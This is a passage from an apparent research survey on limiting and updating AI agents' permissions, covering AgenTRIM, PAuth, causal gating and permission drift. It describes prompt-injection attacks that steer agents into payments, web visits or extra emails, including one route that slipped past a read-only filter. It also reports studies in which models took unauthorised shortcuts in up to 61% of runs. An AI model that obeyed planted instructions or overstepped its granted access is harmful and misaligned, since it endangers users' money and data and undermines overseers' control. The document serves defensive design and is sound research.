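The program completed every task in all four set-ups, except that at a λ of 0.5 the fourth failed half the tasks that required a risky tool. Iyer and Babu then repeated the two strictest set-ups with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For every model, risky calls fell from 25% of trials to none, and the models completed all the tasks that required authorisation. Gating used about 17% more tokens because the agent sometimes took an extra step to obtain authorisation. Iyer and Babu did not measure delay.

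These results are less impressive than they look. The rate of zero follows from the design, because an agent cannot call a tool that the system has removed. The 25% follows from the benchmark, because 20 of its 80 difficult tasks contained a shortcut that the older method would expose. Iyer and Babu acknowledge both points and say the method still needs testing on a benchmark that somebody else wrote.

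Gating also depends on where the authorising facts come from. When the researchers let planted text set those facts, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as without the authorisation check. The contracts in RiskGate show how easy this mistake is to make, because they treat reading an email as establishing approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu say such facts come from verified data or explicit user action, but opening an email is poor evidence that anyone wants it deleted.

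The method does not limit a risky tool's arguments once the tool appears, so the agent could still pay the wrong amount after the employee confirms a payment.

### AgenTRIM: filtering tools and judging risky calls

Causal gating assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first checks what the tools do. Before deployment, it reads the agent's code to list the tools, sends the agent prompts designed to trigger each one, and examines the resulting records. It then rewrites the tools' descriptions to match what they did. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist.

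AgenTRIM then labels each tool. By default, tools that change something are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk. When the agent proposes its next calls, the software responds in one of three ways:

- If all the proposed tools are low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool.
- If all are high-risk, the agent keeps access only to those it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, the agent keeps the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk ones again later.

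The filter alone would not stop a planted instruction to send money, because an agent that proposed only the payment tool would keep access to it. A second model therefore acts as a judge and must approve every high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the user's request and the progress so far, but not the agent's reasoning. This separation makes it harder for a misled agent to mislead the judge, but it doesn't fully isolate the judge, because the summary draws on tool outputs, which may include planted text.

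Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. AgentDojo simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging system Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants that combine a task with an attack. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instructions. The table gives results for GPT-4o with one common style of attack, averaged over five runs.

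| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | Tasks completed under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 13.4% → 0% | 47.1% → 69.7% |
| Travel | 6.6% → 0% | 66.4% → 73.7% |
| Banking | 36.5% → 0.9% | 76.5% → 72.4% |
| Slack | 56.4% → 12.7% | 60.9% → 58.9% |
| All | 24.3% → 2.3% | 60.4% → 69.2% |

When not under attack, GPT-4o completed 77.1% of tasks with AgenTRIM and 71.1% without it. This improvement is surprising because permission controls usually make an agent less useful. It may come from the progress summaries, since task completion fell sharply when the researchers removed them. The smaller GPT-4o mini, also not under attack, completed slightly fewer tasks with AgenTRIM (66.0%) than without it (67.4%). Betser and colleagues do not report wrongful refusals separately, so it's unclear how many failures AgenTRIM caused.

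The extra checks increased the average task time from 4.9 seconds to 8.8 and roughly doubled the cost per task. The delay might not bother an employee waiting for an invoice, but it would be noticeable in a call centre.

Narrowing permissions only once, before a task begins, can leave an agent without tools it needs, because agents often find out which tools they need only after they have started. One of AgentDojo's standard defences is a simpler filter that has the model choose its tools before it begins a task. In the same tests, this reduced successful attacks to 4.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 71.1% to 62.8%.

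Most of the attacks that got past AgenTRIM told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classed the tool for visiting websites as low-risk because it only reads, so the judge did not examine the call. The attack appeared in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time. In health care, reading is often the main danger, because an agent can do harm by opening the wrong patient's record. Betser and colleagues say that an organisation could label such tools high-risk. But when they labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks, so a hospital would have to choose its labels carefully.

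### PAuth: deriving exact limits from the request

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further and derive the permitted arguments. They argue that ordinary OAuth permissions cover a type of action, such as "transfer money", but not the amount or the recipient. Finer categories such as "transfer up to $500" would help only a little, because the right amount may depend on information the agent has not yet looked up.

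Their system is called PAuth. Suppose a user writes: "if my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account". PAuth handles the request as follows:

1. The user signs the text digitally, so that the agent cannot change it without detection.
2. Citi and Chase each receive the text. At each bank, a model translates it into a short program in a restricted language.
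3. Ordinary software turns the program into rules for that bank's own tools. Chase's rule permits a transfer of a quarter of the balance to the Citi card, provided the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the signed balance. Chase checks the signature, works out the amount for itself and accepts the transfer.

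If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, the request does not match the rule, and Chase asks the user whether to allow it. No model takes part in the decision after step 2, and the model in that step never reads emails or web pages. However, it does receive descriptions of the other services' tools, so a dishonest service might still influence it.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 95 tasks from AgentDojo and five shopping tasks of their own. They also wrote 634 calls that no task required, such as payments of the wrong amount or to the wrong person. PAuth stopped all of them, while an OAuth-style permission allowed every call that used the right tool with altered arguments. The researchers mainly used GPT-4.1, and three other models made no translation errors on parts of the benchmark. The results were the same when the researchers ran the tools as separate services on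 the agent platform OpenClaw, although the services still contained invented data.

With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of 100 legitimate tasks without asking the user anything. The other 29 requests left out information or pointed to a file that contained it, so stopping them was not exactly wrong, but it still interrupted the user. PAuth accepted every task once the researchers had reworded the vague ones. For example, one task was to "check and update" next month's rent payment, and the reworded version added that the rent should be 1,200. Real employees write vague requests too, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to what a company would experience.

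Sharma and colleagues use "block" to mean "ask the user", so PAuth's protection still depends on the user rejecting a bad call. They argue that PAuth asks much less often than a system that seeks approval for every step. In their benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls. They did not measure delay. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own translation.

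PAuth also sends the full request to every connected service. If a doctor asked an agent to book a kidney scan and order office supplies, the stationery supplier could receive the medical details. A hospital would need to split such requests before sending them.

These results do not support ranking the four systems, because the tests measured different things. AgenTRIM's 2.3% counts attacks that a live model carried out. PAuth's perfect score covers calls that the researchers scripted, and causal gating's perfect score covers tools that the agent could not see. SkillScope's tests covered excessive actions in the skills themselves and did not measure how often planted instructions succeeded.

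### "Settle the outstanding invoices"

PAuth works best when a request has only one reasonable meaning. For example, an employee might tell the finance team's agent to "settle the outstanding invoices" when the company has three unpaid invoices. "Outstanding" could mean either overdue or simply unpaid.

| Invoice | Due | Amount | If "outstanding" means overdue | If it means unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
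| Cleaner | 1 March | £400 | Pay | Pay |
| Electricity | 5 March | £900 | Pay | Pay |
| Landlord | 31 March | £6,000 | Do not pay | Pay |
| Total permitted | | | £1,300 | £7,300 |

Both readings are sensible, but one permits more than five times as much spending. Hiding tools would not help, because the agent needs the payment tool under either reading. A judge like AgenTRIM's might approve the landlord's payment, since it fits the wording of the request. Under PAuth, the bank's model would have to choose one reading, and the resulting rule would be precise but would not show that the request was ambiguous.

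PAuth's restricted language also has no loops, so it cannot directly express "pay each invoice" before the number of invoices is known. The agent would probably have to look up the invoices first and then restate the request with suppliers and amounts.

The agent would also do well to resolve the ambiguity by restating the request. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent repeat its interpretation for the user to confirm, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. The employee might see "pay the cleaner £400 and the electricity company £900, total £1,300" and either approve it or add the landlord, so one short question would settle every payee and amount.

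They regard ambiguity as separate from authorisation, and assume for the rest of their paper that requests are clear. They are right that OAuth grants too much even when a request is clear. But an organisation that relies on derived permissions needs to solve both problems, because a precise limit is of little use if the request was misunderstood.

Confirmation would not catch everything. If a fraudster had added a fake £700 invoice to the company's records, the agent could include it in the summary, and a busy employee might approve it. PAuth's signatures would show that the £700 figure came from the company's records, but not that the company owed the money.

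Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages, which suits this task well. The agent would begin in read-only mode, with permission only to read the invoices. After it had found them and the employee had confirmed the list, it would move to execute mode, with permission to make only those payments.

### Letting a model write the limits

A model that writes permissions can make them too narrow or too broad, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that errors in a policy can break legitimate functions or create new vulnerabilities. People tend to notice the broken functions first. Somebody complains if the agent can't pay the cleaner, but nobody may realise that it can also pay the landlord early until the money has gone.

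Sharma and colleagues argue that PAuth's translation errors would nearly always be harmless. A faulty rule would let an attack through only if it happened to match the attacker's account number and amount, which is very unlikely. This argument is convincing for random errors but less so for misinterpretations, because two models can misinterpret a request in the same way. If the agent's model and the bank's model both take "outstanding" to mean unpaid, the agent will request £6,000 for the landlord and the rule will allow that payment.

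Letting an agent revise its own limits during a task would be riskier still. A planted instruction that got the agent to pay a fraudster could also get it to permit the payment. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish between choosing within existing permissions and expanding them. An agent that uses a supplier directory to find the electricity company's account is choosing within its permissions. Paying a new supplier in response to an email would require an expansion, which someone with the authority to grant it has to approve.

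The usual reply to these worries is that people can set a fixed upper limit, which the model can lower but never raise. The intersection rule already allows this. A model could write the permissions for the task, while people write those for the user, the agent and the mode. Even a badly mistaken task limit could not then allow anything that any of the other three forbids.

Suppose the company's managers let the agent pay approved suppliers up to £1,000 at a time and £2,000 a day. If the model misreads the request and permits all three payments, the agent can still pay only the cleaner and the electricity company, and must refer the £6,000 payment to the landlord to an employee. Even if the model's limits fail completely, the agent could misspend at most £2,000 a day, and only on approved suppliers.

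The narrower limit is still needed when there is an upper limit. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an agent with a $500 cap whose user asks it to pay $100. The cap alone would let it pay $499. Similarly, the company's limits would not stop the agent from paying the cleaner £900 instead of £400.

Both limits also have to reach the system that moves the money. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to one person, which another component then turns into a general permission to send email. The mail service checks that permission correctly and still lets the agent write to anyone. PAuth could face a similar problem with services that have not adopted it. For those services, Sharma and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that checks each call and then uses an ordinary, broad OAuth permission. Anyone who took over the intermediary could use that permission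 directly.

An upper limit must allow the largest payment the agent should make without help, so it's nearly as broad as the fixed role that task-based permissions were meant to improve on. The company should therefore set the limit assuming that the model will sometimes misread a request. If managers could not accept losing £2,000 in a day, they should lower the limit and have employees make more of the payments.

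## Why do an agent's permissions go out of date?

The £2,000 daily cap on the finance team's agent suits a particular model, set of tools and job. Any of these can change while the cap stays the same. Scope drift is the growing mismatch between an agent's recorded permissions and what its job now requires or its tools now do. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, warn that an agent can outgrow its bounds without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

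Drift can leave an agent with a permission it doesn't need, without one it does need, or with a record that misleads the people who rely on it. For the refund agent, it might happen in these ways:

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The new model searches transactions five times per refund, not twice | Misleading record; missing permission if a quota allows only two searches |
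| A tool, under the same name | The refund tool can now also waive loan interest | Excess permission and a misleading record |
| A skill or sub-agent | A new skill requires fraud reports that the agent may not read | Missing permission; excess if a new sub-agent brings a broad login |
| The business process | The bank abolishes the monthly fee | Excess permission |
| The responsible employee | The agent's owner moves to the mortgage department | Misleading record; excess if the agent keeps using the owner's old rights |
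| A temporary exception | The bank raises the limit to £500 for a week and never lowers it | Excess permission |

People notice missing permissions sooner than unneeded ones, so an organisation that acts only when something breaks will mostly add permissions and seldom remove them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory between tasks, found a similar gap, with many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them during operation or letting them expire with age.

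### A new model with the same permissions

If the bank replaces the refund agent's model without changing any permissions, the enforcement point will accept the same actions as before, but the agent may request different ones.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared models on 110 programming tasks in the same surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.6 used one command, which prints selected lines of a file, for 6.9% of its reads, while Opus 5 used it for 57.7%. GPT-5.4 took an average of 24.4 actions per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. Changing a model's settings can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions at medium reasoning effort and 43.4 at very high, so a quota on actions that suits one setting could block legitimate work at another.

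Some of these differences affect what an enforcement point can check. GPT-5.4 made 55% of its edits through short Python scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% that way. If an organisation checks only the editing tool, a new model that uses scripts more often will make more of its changes unchecked.

A test of whether the new model does the job equally well could miss changes in how it works. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair still differed measurably in at least two of six aspects of how they worked, such as the number of actions they took or how often they ran tests. These were coding agents, and nobody has published a similar comparison for agents that handle refunds, but there is no obvious reason why bank agents would be more uniform.

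Models also differ in how often they exceed their authority when they have the chance. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a legitimate route and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent drafting a follow-up email already had the contact record it needed but could also search a manager's mailbox. Models took unauthorised actions in anywhere from 3% to 61% of runs. (The paper's "authorization drift" means overreach during a task, not permissions that stop fitting the job.)

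The tasks offered many tempting shortcuts, so these rates don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary work, but they do show that one model's good behaviour is a poor guide to another's. The model with the 3% rate completed only 27% of its tasks, while every model that completed at least 90% overreached in at least 43% of runs. Upgrading to a model that completes more tasks might therefore increase overreach. That isn't inevitable, since the shortcuts were mostly avoidable. In Lee and colleagues' tests on patient records, Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers that a task didn't need.

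A new model can require a fresh review even when an agent's permissions stay the same. Suppose a bank's reviewers knew that its refund agent could read every customer's transactions, and accepted this because the old model had only ever opened the account in question. When a customer reports a duplicate fee, the new model might open other accounts to see whether they show the same fee. The bank's reason for approving the permission would then no longer hold.

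Strictly speaking, the reviewers should have removed that access already. But even a well-chosen permission depends on an estimate of how the model will behave. If the old model issued one wrong refund in 1,000 and the new one issues one in 100, the bank will lose about ten times as much on refunds of the same size, even though every payment is still under the £100 limit.

The bank also has to test the new model in the conditions it will work in. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes experiments in which a replacement model inherited its predecessor's history, and its reasoning in shopping and travel-planning tasks shifted towards the old model's. A test that starts with an empty history may therefore not show how an agent will behave when it takes over months of its predecessor's notes.

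### Tools that change under the same name

When a bank approves a tool, it usually records the tool's name and perhaps a version number. The supplier controls the code behind that name and can add, remove or change functions.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) traced 9,273 versions of 515 tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. When the researchers simulated such changes, GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, largely because the agents made more planning and reasoning errors. Tool changes would also cause problems for a bank that denies by default. If a supplier replaced the refund tool with one under a new name, the enforcement point would refuse every refund until someone approved the replacement.

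Some changes leave even the tool's definition untouched. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on cases in which a number kept its range, such as 1 to 4, but changed meaning. Suppose a fraud-check tool rates refunds from 1 (safest) to 4 (riskiest), and the supplier reverses the scale. An agent allowed to pay refunds rated 1 or 2 would then pay the riskiest and refuse the safest, even though the bank's record would look the same as on the day of approval.

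Public registries make such changes hard to detect. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a supplier can add a payment function without the change appearing there.

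These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a reworded description counts as a silent change and servers with only one version are left out. About 21% of all servers in the registry had changed. The most worrying group is the 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

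Fixing the version number doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent identical requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with the version numbers fixed. Seven tools began to respond differently:

- three weather tools had new content;
- a tool that recommends documentation gradually drifted away from its original answers;
- three changed the form of their error messages, because reinstalling them had brought in a newer supporting library.

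The researchers found no evidence of malice, and none of these changes gave an agent new powers. But the library example shows that a tool can change even when its developer does nothing.

### More tools, and more that take actions

Organisations also have far more tools to choose from. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) identified 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected tool servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used a model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human labellers agreed with 81% of the model's classifications.

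Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period, mainly because more people downloaded general tools for controlling a browser or a computer. They made up only 36% of the tools available. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are a rough proxy for use because they count installations, not calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. Software development accounted for 90% of server downloads, and tools that a bank builds for itself don't appear in the data. Stein also didn't track changes to individual servers, so the study shows how the supply grew but not how often an approved tool's function changed.

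The growth matters for permissions because each server offers about nine tools on average, by Stein's figures. A bank that approves a server by name therefore approves several tools at once, along with any that the supplier adds later. Additions are much more common than removals. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 861 servers whose descriptions include a tool count, and over 89 days that count rose 248 times and fell 17 times. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. If a bank got used to approving additions quickly when most of them only read data, that habit is now more dangerous.

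### New skills and sub-agents

Revising a skill can change what an agent tries to do without changing what it is permitted to do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, sampled 7,959 skill files from public code repositories and found that developers had revised at least 40% of them. Of the revisions, 55% changed a rule or procedure. In a sandbox, agents took a newly required action more often when they had the revised skill.

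If someone adds the instruction "check for open fraud reports first" to the refund agent's skill, the agent needs a permission that it may not have. If a later revision drops that step, the agent keeps a permission it no longer needs. People can make either edit without opening the access system, so they may not realise that the permissions need to change too.

A new sub-agent is riskier because it may have its own login. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "agentic authority drift" for such changes, which include a new tool that can write data, a broader credential or a weaker approval rule. An ordinary inventory of software components can miss them because the model and the application's code may be unchanged.

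Large firms may have trouble knowing which agents to check. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. At Stripe, a single agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams continually create and modify their own agents. If a shared platform's template for new agents grants too much access, every agent built from it also has that excess access.

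### When the organisation changes

Permissions can go out of date even if the technology stays the same. If the bank starts charging its fee every six months, the refund agent's three-month limit on transaction history becomes too short to find duplicates. The lender whose agents followed a superseded credit-check policy had a related problem, but its policy was out of date, not its tool permissions.

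When an employee changes jobs, the effect on their agent depends on how the bank connected the two. If the agent uses the employee's current permissions, it may suddenly lose access. If it uses a copy made at setup, it may keep rights the employee no longer has. If the employee is only listed as the owner, the agent will work as before, but questions about a wrong refund will go to an owner who now works in the mortgage department.

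An agent can also inherit a person's place in an approval process. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, describes an agent that took an engineer's place in a process that required a second person. The process still counted the engineer as that person, even though the engineer was no longer making the decision. The record would show two approvers when only one person had considered the matter.

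Temporary exceptions persist because granting and removing them are separate jobs. After a billing error, an employee who needs a higher refund limit has a strong reason to request it, but nobody has as strong a reason to lower it a week later. A permission can also go out of date during a single task. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may queue a message and send it after the recipient's details have changed or someone has withdrawn the approval.

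*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a small scale, using "privilege creep" to mean a permission that remains available after the last step that needed it. In its simplest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a message. If the agent receives each permission only when it first needs it but never loses one, it can still read files and change settings while it sends the message, though it no longer needs to do either.

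Across 12 simulated workflows, this gradual method left just as many unneeded permissions in place as granting everything the task needed at the start. It reduced early access but didn't remove permissions the agent had finished with. The researchers also ran one email task with a small live model and planted a request for a second email after the approved one. The agent sent the second email in all nine runs where its permission to send persisted, and in none of the three where it expired. The test was tiny, and the researchers told the system exactly when each permission stopped being needed, which a bank would have to work out for itself.

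### How quickly could a set of tools change?

Suppose an agent uses 25 tools, and each has a 2% chance per month of a change that affects its permissions. Over a quarter, that makes 25 × 3 = 75 opportunities for a change. If they are all independent, the probability of at least one change is

1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 78%

A bank that reviewed this agent's permissions once a quarter would usually find that something had changed since the last review, with an average of 1.5 changes between reviews.

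These inputs are invented, and treating the tools' updates as independent is a simplification. If one supplier provided all 25 tools and always updated them together, the probability would be only 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, but each update would require the bank to check 25 tools at once.

Real changes also cluster in a few servers. In Bharti's records of the official registry, about 1.5% of servers changed their entry on a typical day. Within 30 days, 12% had changed, and within 89 days, 19% had, although the 89-day figure is less reliable because it rests on few starting dates. Compounding the daily rate, as in the calculation above, gives much higher figures of 36% and 73%, because the same servers kept changing. The busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed.

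Even so, 78% could be too low for a particular agent. If one of its 25 tools had a 50% chance of changing each month and the other 24 never changed, the average would still be 2%, but the probability of at least one change in the quarter would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The bank would keep checking the same tool, while the others stayed as approved. Bharti measured registry entries, not what the tools did, so the rate and pattern may be different for changes in behaviour.

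### How common are outdated permissions?

None of these studies measures how many agents in working banks, hospitals or other regulated organisations have outdated permissions. The registry studies count changes to public listings, many of which would not affect anyone's permissions. *CreepScope* measures leftover permissions directly, but only in simulations.

The closest evidence from a regulated firm comes from the lender whose access reviews found permissions that no role justified. But those permissions were too broad from the start, so they show over-privilege, not drift. The lender's report also gives no count.

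Surveys by companies that sell identity-security products need particular caution because they usually collect managers' impressions, and the seller benefits if the answers are alarming. For example, Strata, which sells identity software, ran a survey with the Cloud Security Alliance in which most organisations could not fully trace agents' actions to a person. This suggests that many would struggle to find outdated permissions, but it doesn't show how many outdated permissions they have.

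A good measurement would compare the permissions of a sample of agents with their actual duties on at least two dates, and count excess, missing and misleading entries separately. Activity logs alone wouldn't be enough. If the refund agent corrects annual fees every January, it still needs that permission after eleven months without using it.

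## How can permissions be kept accurate as agents change?

To keep permissions accurate, a bank has to record what each one is for and recheck it when something it depends on changes. An access system usually records that the refund agent may correct annual fees, but not why, so a reviewer who finds the permission unused in November can't tell whether it is obsolete or will be needed in January. The bank repeats a cycle of registering agents, linking changes to approvals, retesting, releasing gradually, and renewing or revoking permissions. Published designs cover every stage, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from software development and simulations.

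### A record of each permission and its reason

FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, guidance from an industry group for open-source software in finance, recommends a privilege matrix, a table of the systems and data each type of agent can access. Firms write down a business justification for every entry, review the entries regularly, and keep the table under version control. The version history would supply the dates missing from the credit lender's published rule for checking tool calls.

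In one sample entry, a customer service agent can read account information but cannot change anything or transfer money. A bank using this matrix would therefore need a separate entry for the refund agent, with its own justification. FINOS doesn't say how often to review the matrix, and it reports no results from firms that use one.

An entry for each type of agent also leaves out much of what can change. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployed agent by its model and version, the software that runs it, its tools, its credentials, its operating environment, its owner and the time at which all this was in force. A compact record for the refund agent might combine the two approaches:

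| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of fee disputes |
| Model | Exact version and settings |
| Mode | Execute, up to £100 at a time and £150 per customer per day |
| Tools | Transaction search 2.1; refund tool 3.2 |
| Reason for the refund permission | To return duplicate monthly fees to the account the bank charged |
| Approved by | Payments risk manager, 3 March |
| Review again if | The model, a tool, the fee policy or the owner changes |
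| Expires | 3 September |

Software can monitor the technical fields. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording agents' consent to a service's rules, computes a digital fingerprint from the agent's model, tool list and settings, including its system prompt. If the fingerprint changes, the service can require the agent to go through the rules again. A financial service might require this after any change, and a low-risk one only after a new version of its rules. The fingerprint would not change if the bank abolished the monthly fee, so somebody still has to report changes in the business.

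### One update to the refund tool

Suppose the supplier releases version 3.3 of the refund tool, with a new optional field called "pay to". The agent can now send a refund to an account other than the one the bank charged. Every request that worked before still works, so a test for broken functions would pass without detecting this new ability.

A software update can change what an agent can do with an existing tool. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool in Desktop Commander that runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A safety rule written for one shell may not detect a dangerous command written for another.

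The bank's software compares the new definition of the refund tool with a stored copy and finds the extra field. Kraishan found that the public registry does not record tool definitions, so the bank has to keep its own copy. The software keeps the agent on version 3.2 and lists every other approval that relies on the tool. If the supplier runs the tool on its own servers and has already switched, the bank may have to suspend refunds instead.

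The owner then compares the new field with the recorded reason. The permission exists to return money "to the account the bank charged", and the "pay to" field does not serve that purpose. The owner accepts version 3.3 on condition that the enforcement point refuses any request that fills in the field. If the record had read only "issues refunds", a hurried reviewer might have allowed the field.

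After testing, the bank could run the new version in propose mode for a week, then let it issue refunds of up to £20 in a few conversations before restoring the £100 limit. The owner renews the approval with the new version number and expiry date, and the bank withdraws the old version's credentials.

Gradual release also carries a risk because two versions run at once. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's tool server. If an agent creates a code repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent that prepared its request for version 1.4 could publish private code if the request reached a machine still running 1.3. When the request specified a private repository, both versions created one. The bank can protect itself by making the agent state every important value instead of relying on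 a tool's defaults.

### Which updates need a new approval?

Asking the owner about every update would be safe but tiresome. Ameur and colleagues propose keeping an approval only if the new definition allows nothing that the old one did not:

V(new) ⊆ V(old)

V is the set of values a request can give the tool's fields, counting "left blank" as a value. Under version 3.2, "pay to" was always blank. Under version 3.3, it can be any account, so the condition fails and the software prompts the owner. If version 3.3 had instead cut the largest possible refund to £80, the condition would hold and the approval would continue, but the agent's £90 refunds would start to fail.

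The test of the rule covered 604 releases of 39 public tool servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 580 cases, a tool's input fields changed but old requests still worked. Of these changes, 412 allowed some new value, and at least 76 added or widened a field that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes, or how the action runs. Two servers produced most of the serious changes, so the rate elsewhere could be very different.

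The table shows how many times each rule would have asked for a new approval of an existing tool.

| When the software asks again | Requests for approval | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| After any change to the input fields | 1,197 | The same, and changes to descriptions |
| Only if old requests stop working | 617 | All 412 changes that allowed new values |
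| If a request could contain a new value | 645 | New behaviour, if the fields stay the same or narrow |

The proposed rule is clearly better than the compatibility test because it caught all 412 changes with 28 more requests. It required 68% fewer requests than the strictest rule, but that reduction falls to 47% when the 907 new tools the servers added are included, since new tools need approval under every rule.

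A bank can't assume that its agent software requires a new approval when a tool's fields widen. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products and could determine the behaviour of six, none of which required one. In the code editor VS Code, for instance, approvals remained valid because the software attached them to the tool's name.

### Approvals that lapse after a change

Three designs apply the same idea to more than tools. They differ in how much must be reviewed again after a change and in how much evidence their designers have given.

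Hsu and colleagues, whose lead author is a former acting head of the OCC, propose an Agent Reliability Profile for each agent in a financial firm. The profile makes a limited claim that people can test, namely that the agent works reliably within a stated scope:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the agent's level of autonomy, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The claim about actions fails if the agent's entitlements allow anything outside A⁺, even if the agent never does it.

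Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that invalidate it sooner, such as a new model that could alter tested behaviour, a more consequential type of action or the removal of a critical control. The profiles in both of the proposal's worked examples expire after a month. In another example, the supplier of a bank's agent for handling payment exceptions releases a new model. The bank suspends the agent's profile until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory that day.

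The profile also covers drift that would not show up in any software update. If employees approve nearly everything the agent proposes without reading it, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings. A refund agent set to propose mode could in practice be issuing refunds by itself.

Profiles are still a proposal in a working draft, with no results from any bank. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes require a full reassessment and which need only limited retesting. Suspending a profile doesn't stop the agent unless the bank connects the profile to its enforcement point.

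*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that was already running at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its coding agents plan, write, review and test changes to the company's software. A person approves one exact version of a plan, and later one exact commit (a saved version of the code). The approval works once, for one action in one environment. Any new commit, even a trivial one, cancels it.

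In one case, a review produced a new commit after the old one had passed its tests. The system discarded the earlier approval and test results. An hour later, the reviewing agent found that the automatic checks on the new commit still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of accepting them. During the period Pang and colleagues audited, five changes reached a version-specific lock for testing. Three went on to test releases and two stopped.

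This shows that the method can work in a live business, but not how often it would fail. All the researchers work for MewDesign, they had no comparison group, and people kept control of production releases. Some of the agents' restrictions were only written instructions. The code could also change between the check and the action.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to reopen only the decisions that a change affects. Its agents modify engineering designs and run simulations. If someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a knowledge source, the software identifies which of the agent's approved capabilities depended on it. It retests those capabilities, narrows or withdraws any that fail, and keeps the rest. Earlier decisions stay in the history, but they no longer justify new work if their basis has changed.

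Keeping permissions accurate as agents change requires an accurate map of what depends on what. In simulations that hid 20% of the links in such a map, software that treated the hidden links as absent missed 38% of the affected items. Marking those links as unknown instead prevented any misses, but left an average of 1.8 items per run for someone to resolve.

Wang and colleagues built prototypes of selected parts of the framework. Of 29 prepared hazards, the full rules let none through, while the strongest of three simpler set-ups let through 22. The researchers wrote both the rules and the hazards, and warn that the zero should not be read as an estimate of safety. In a more realistic test, an engineering simulation took about 91 seconds, but the agent's permission lasted only 60. The software held back the result until it had compared the current design with the one used in the simulation.

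Exact versions are the better starting point for the refund agent, because the bank then needs no dependency map and an agent with two tools won't generate many unnecessary reviews. A platform with thousands of agents would need something closer to the industrial design.

### Scheduled reviews and reviews after changes

The detailed rules under DORA already require European financial firms to review access rights every year and to update them when changes make it necessary, according to Advisera's *Article 21*. For systems that support critical or important functions, they must do the scheduled review every six months.

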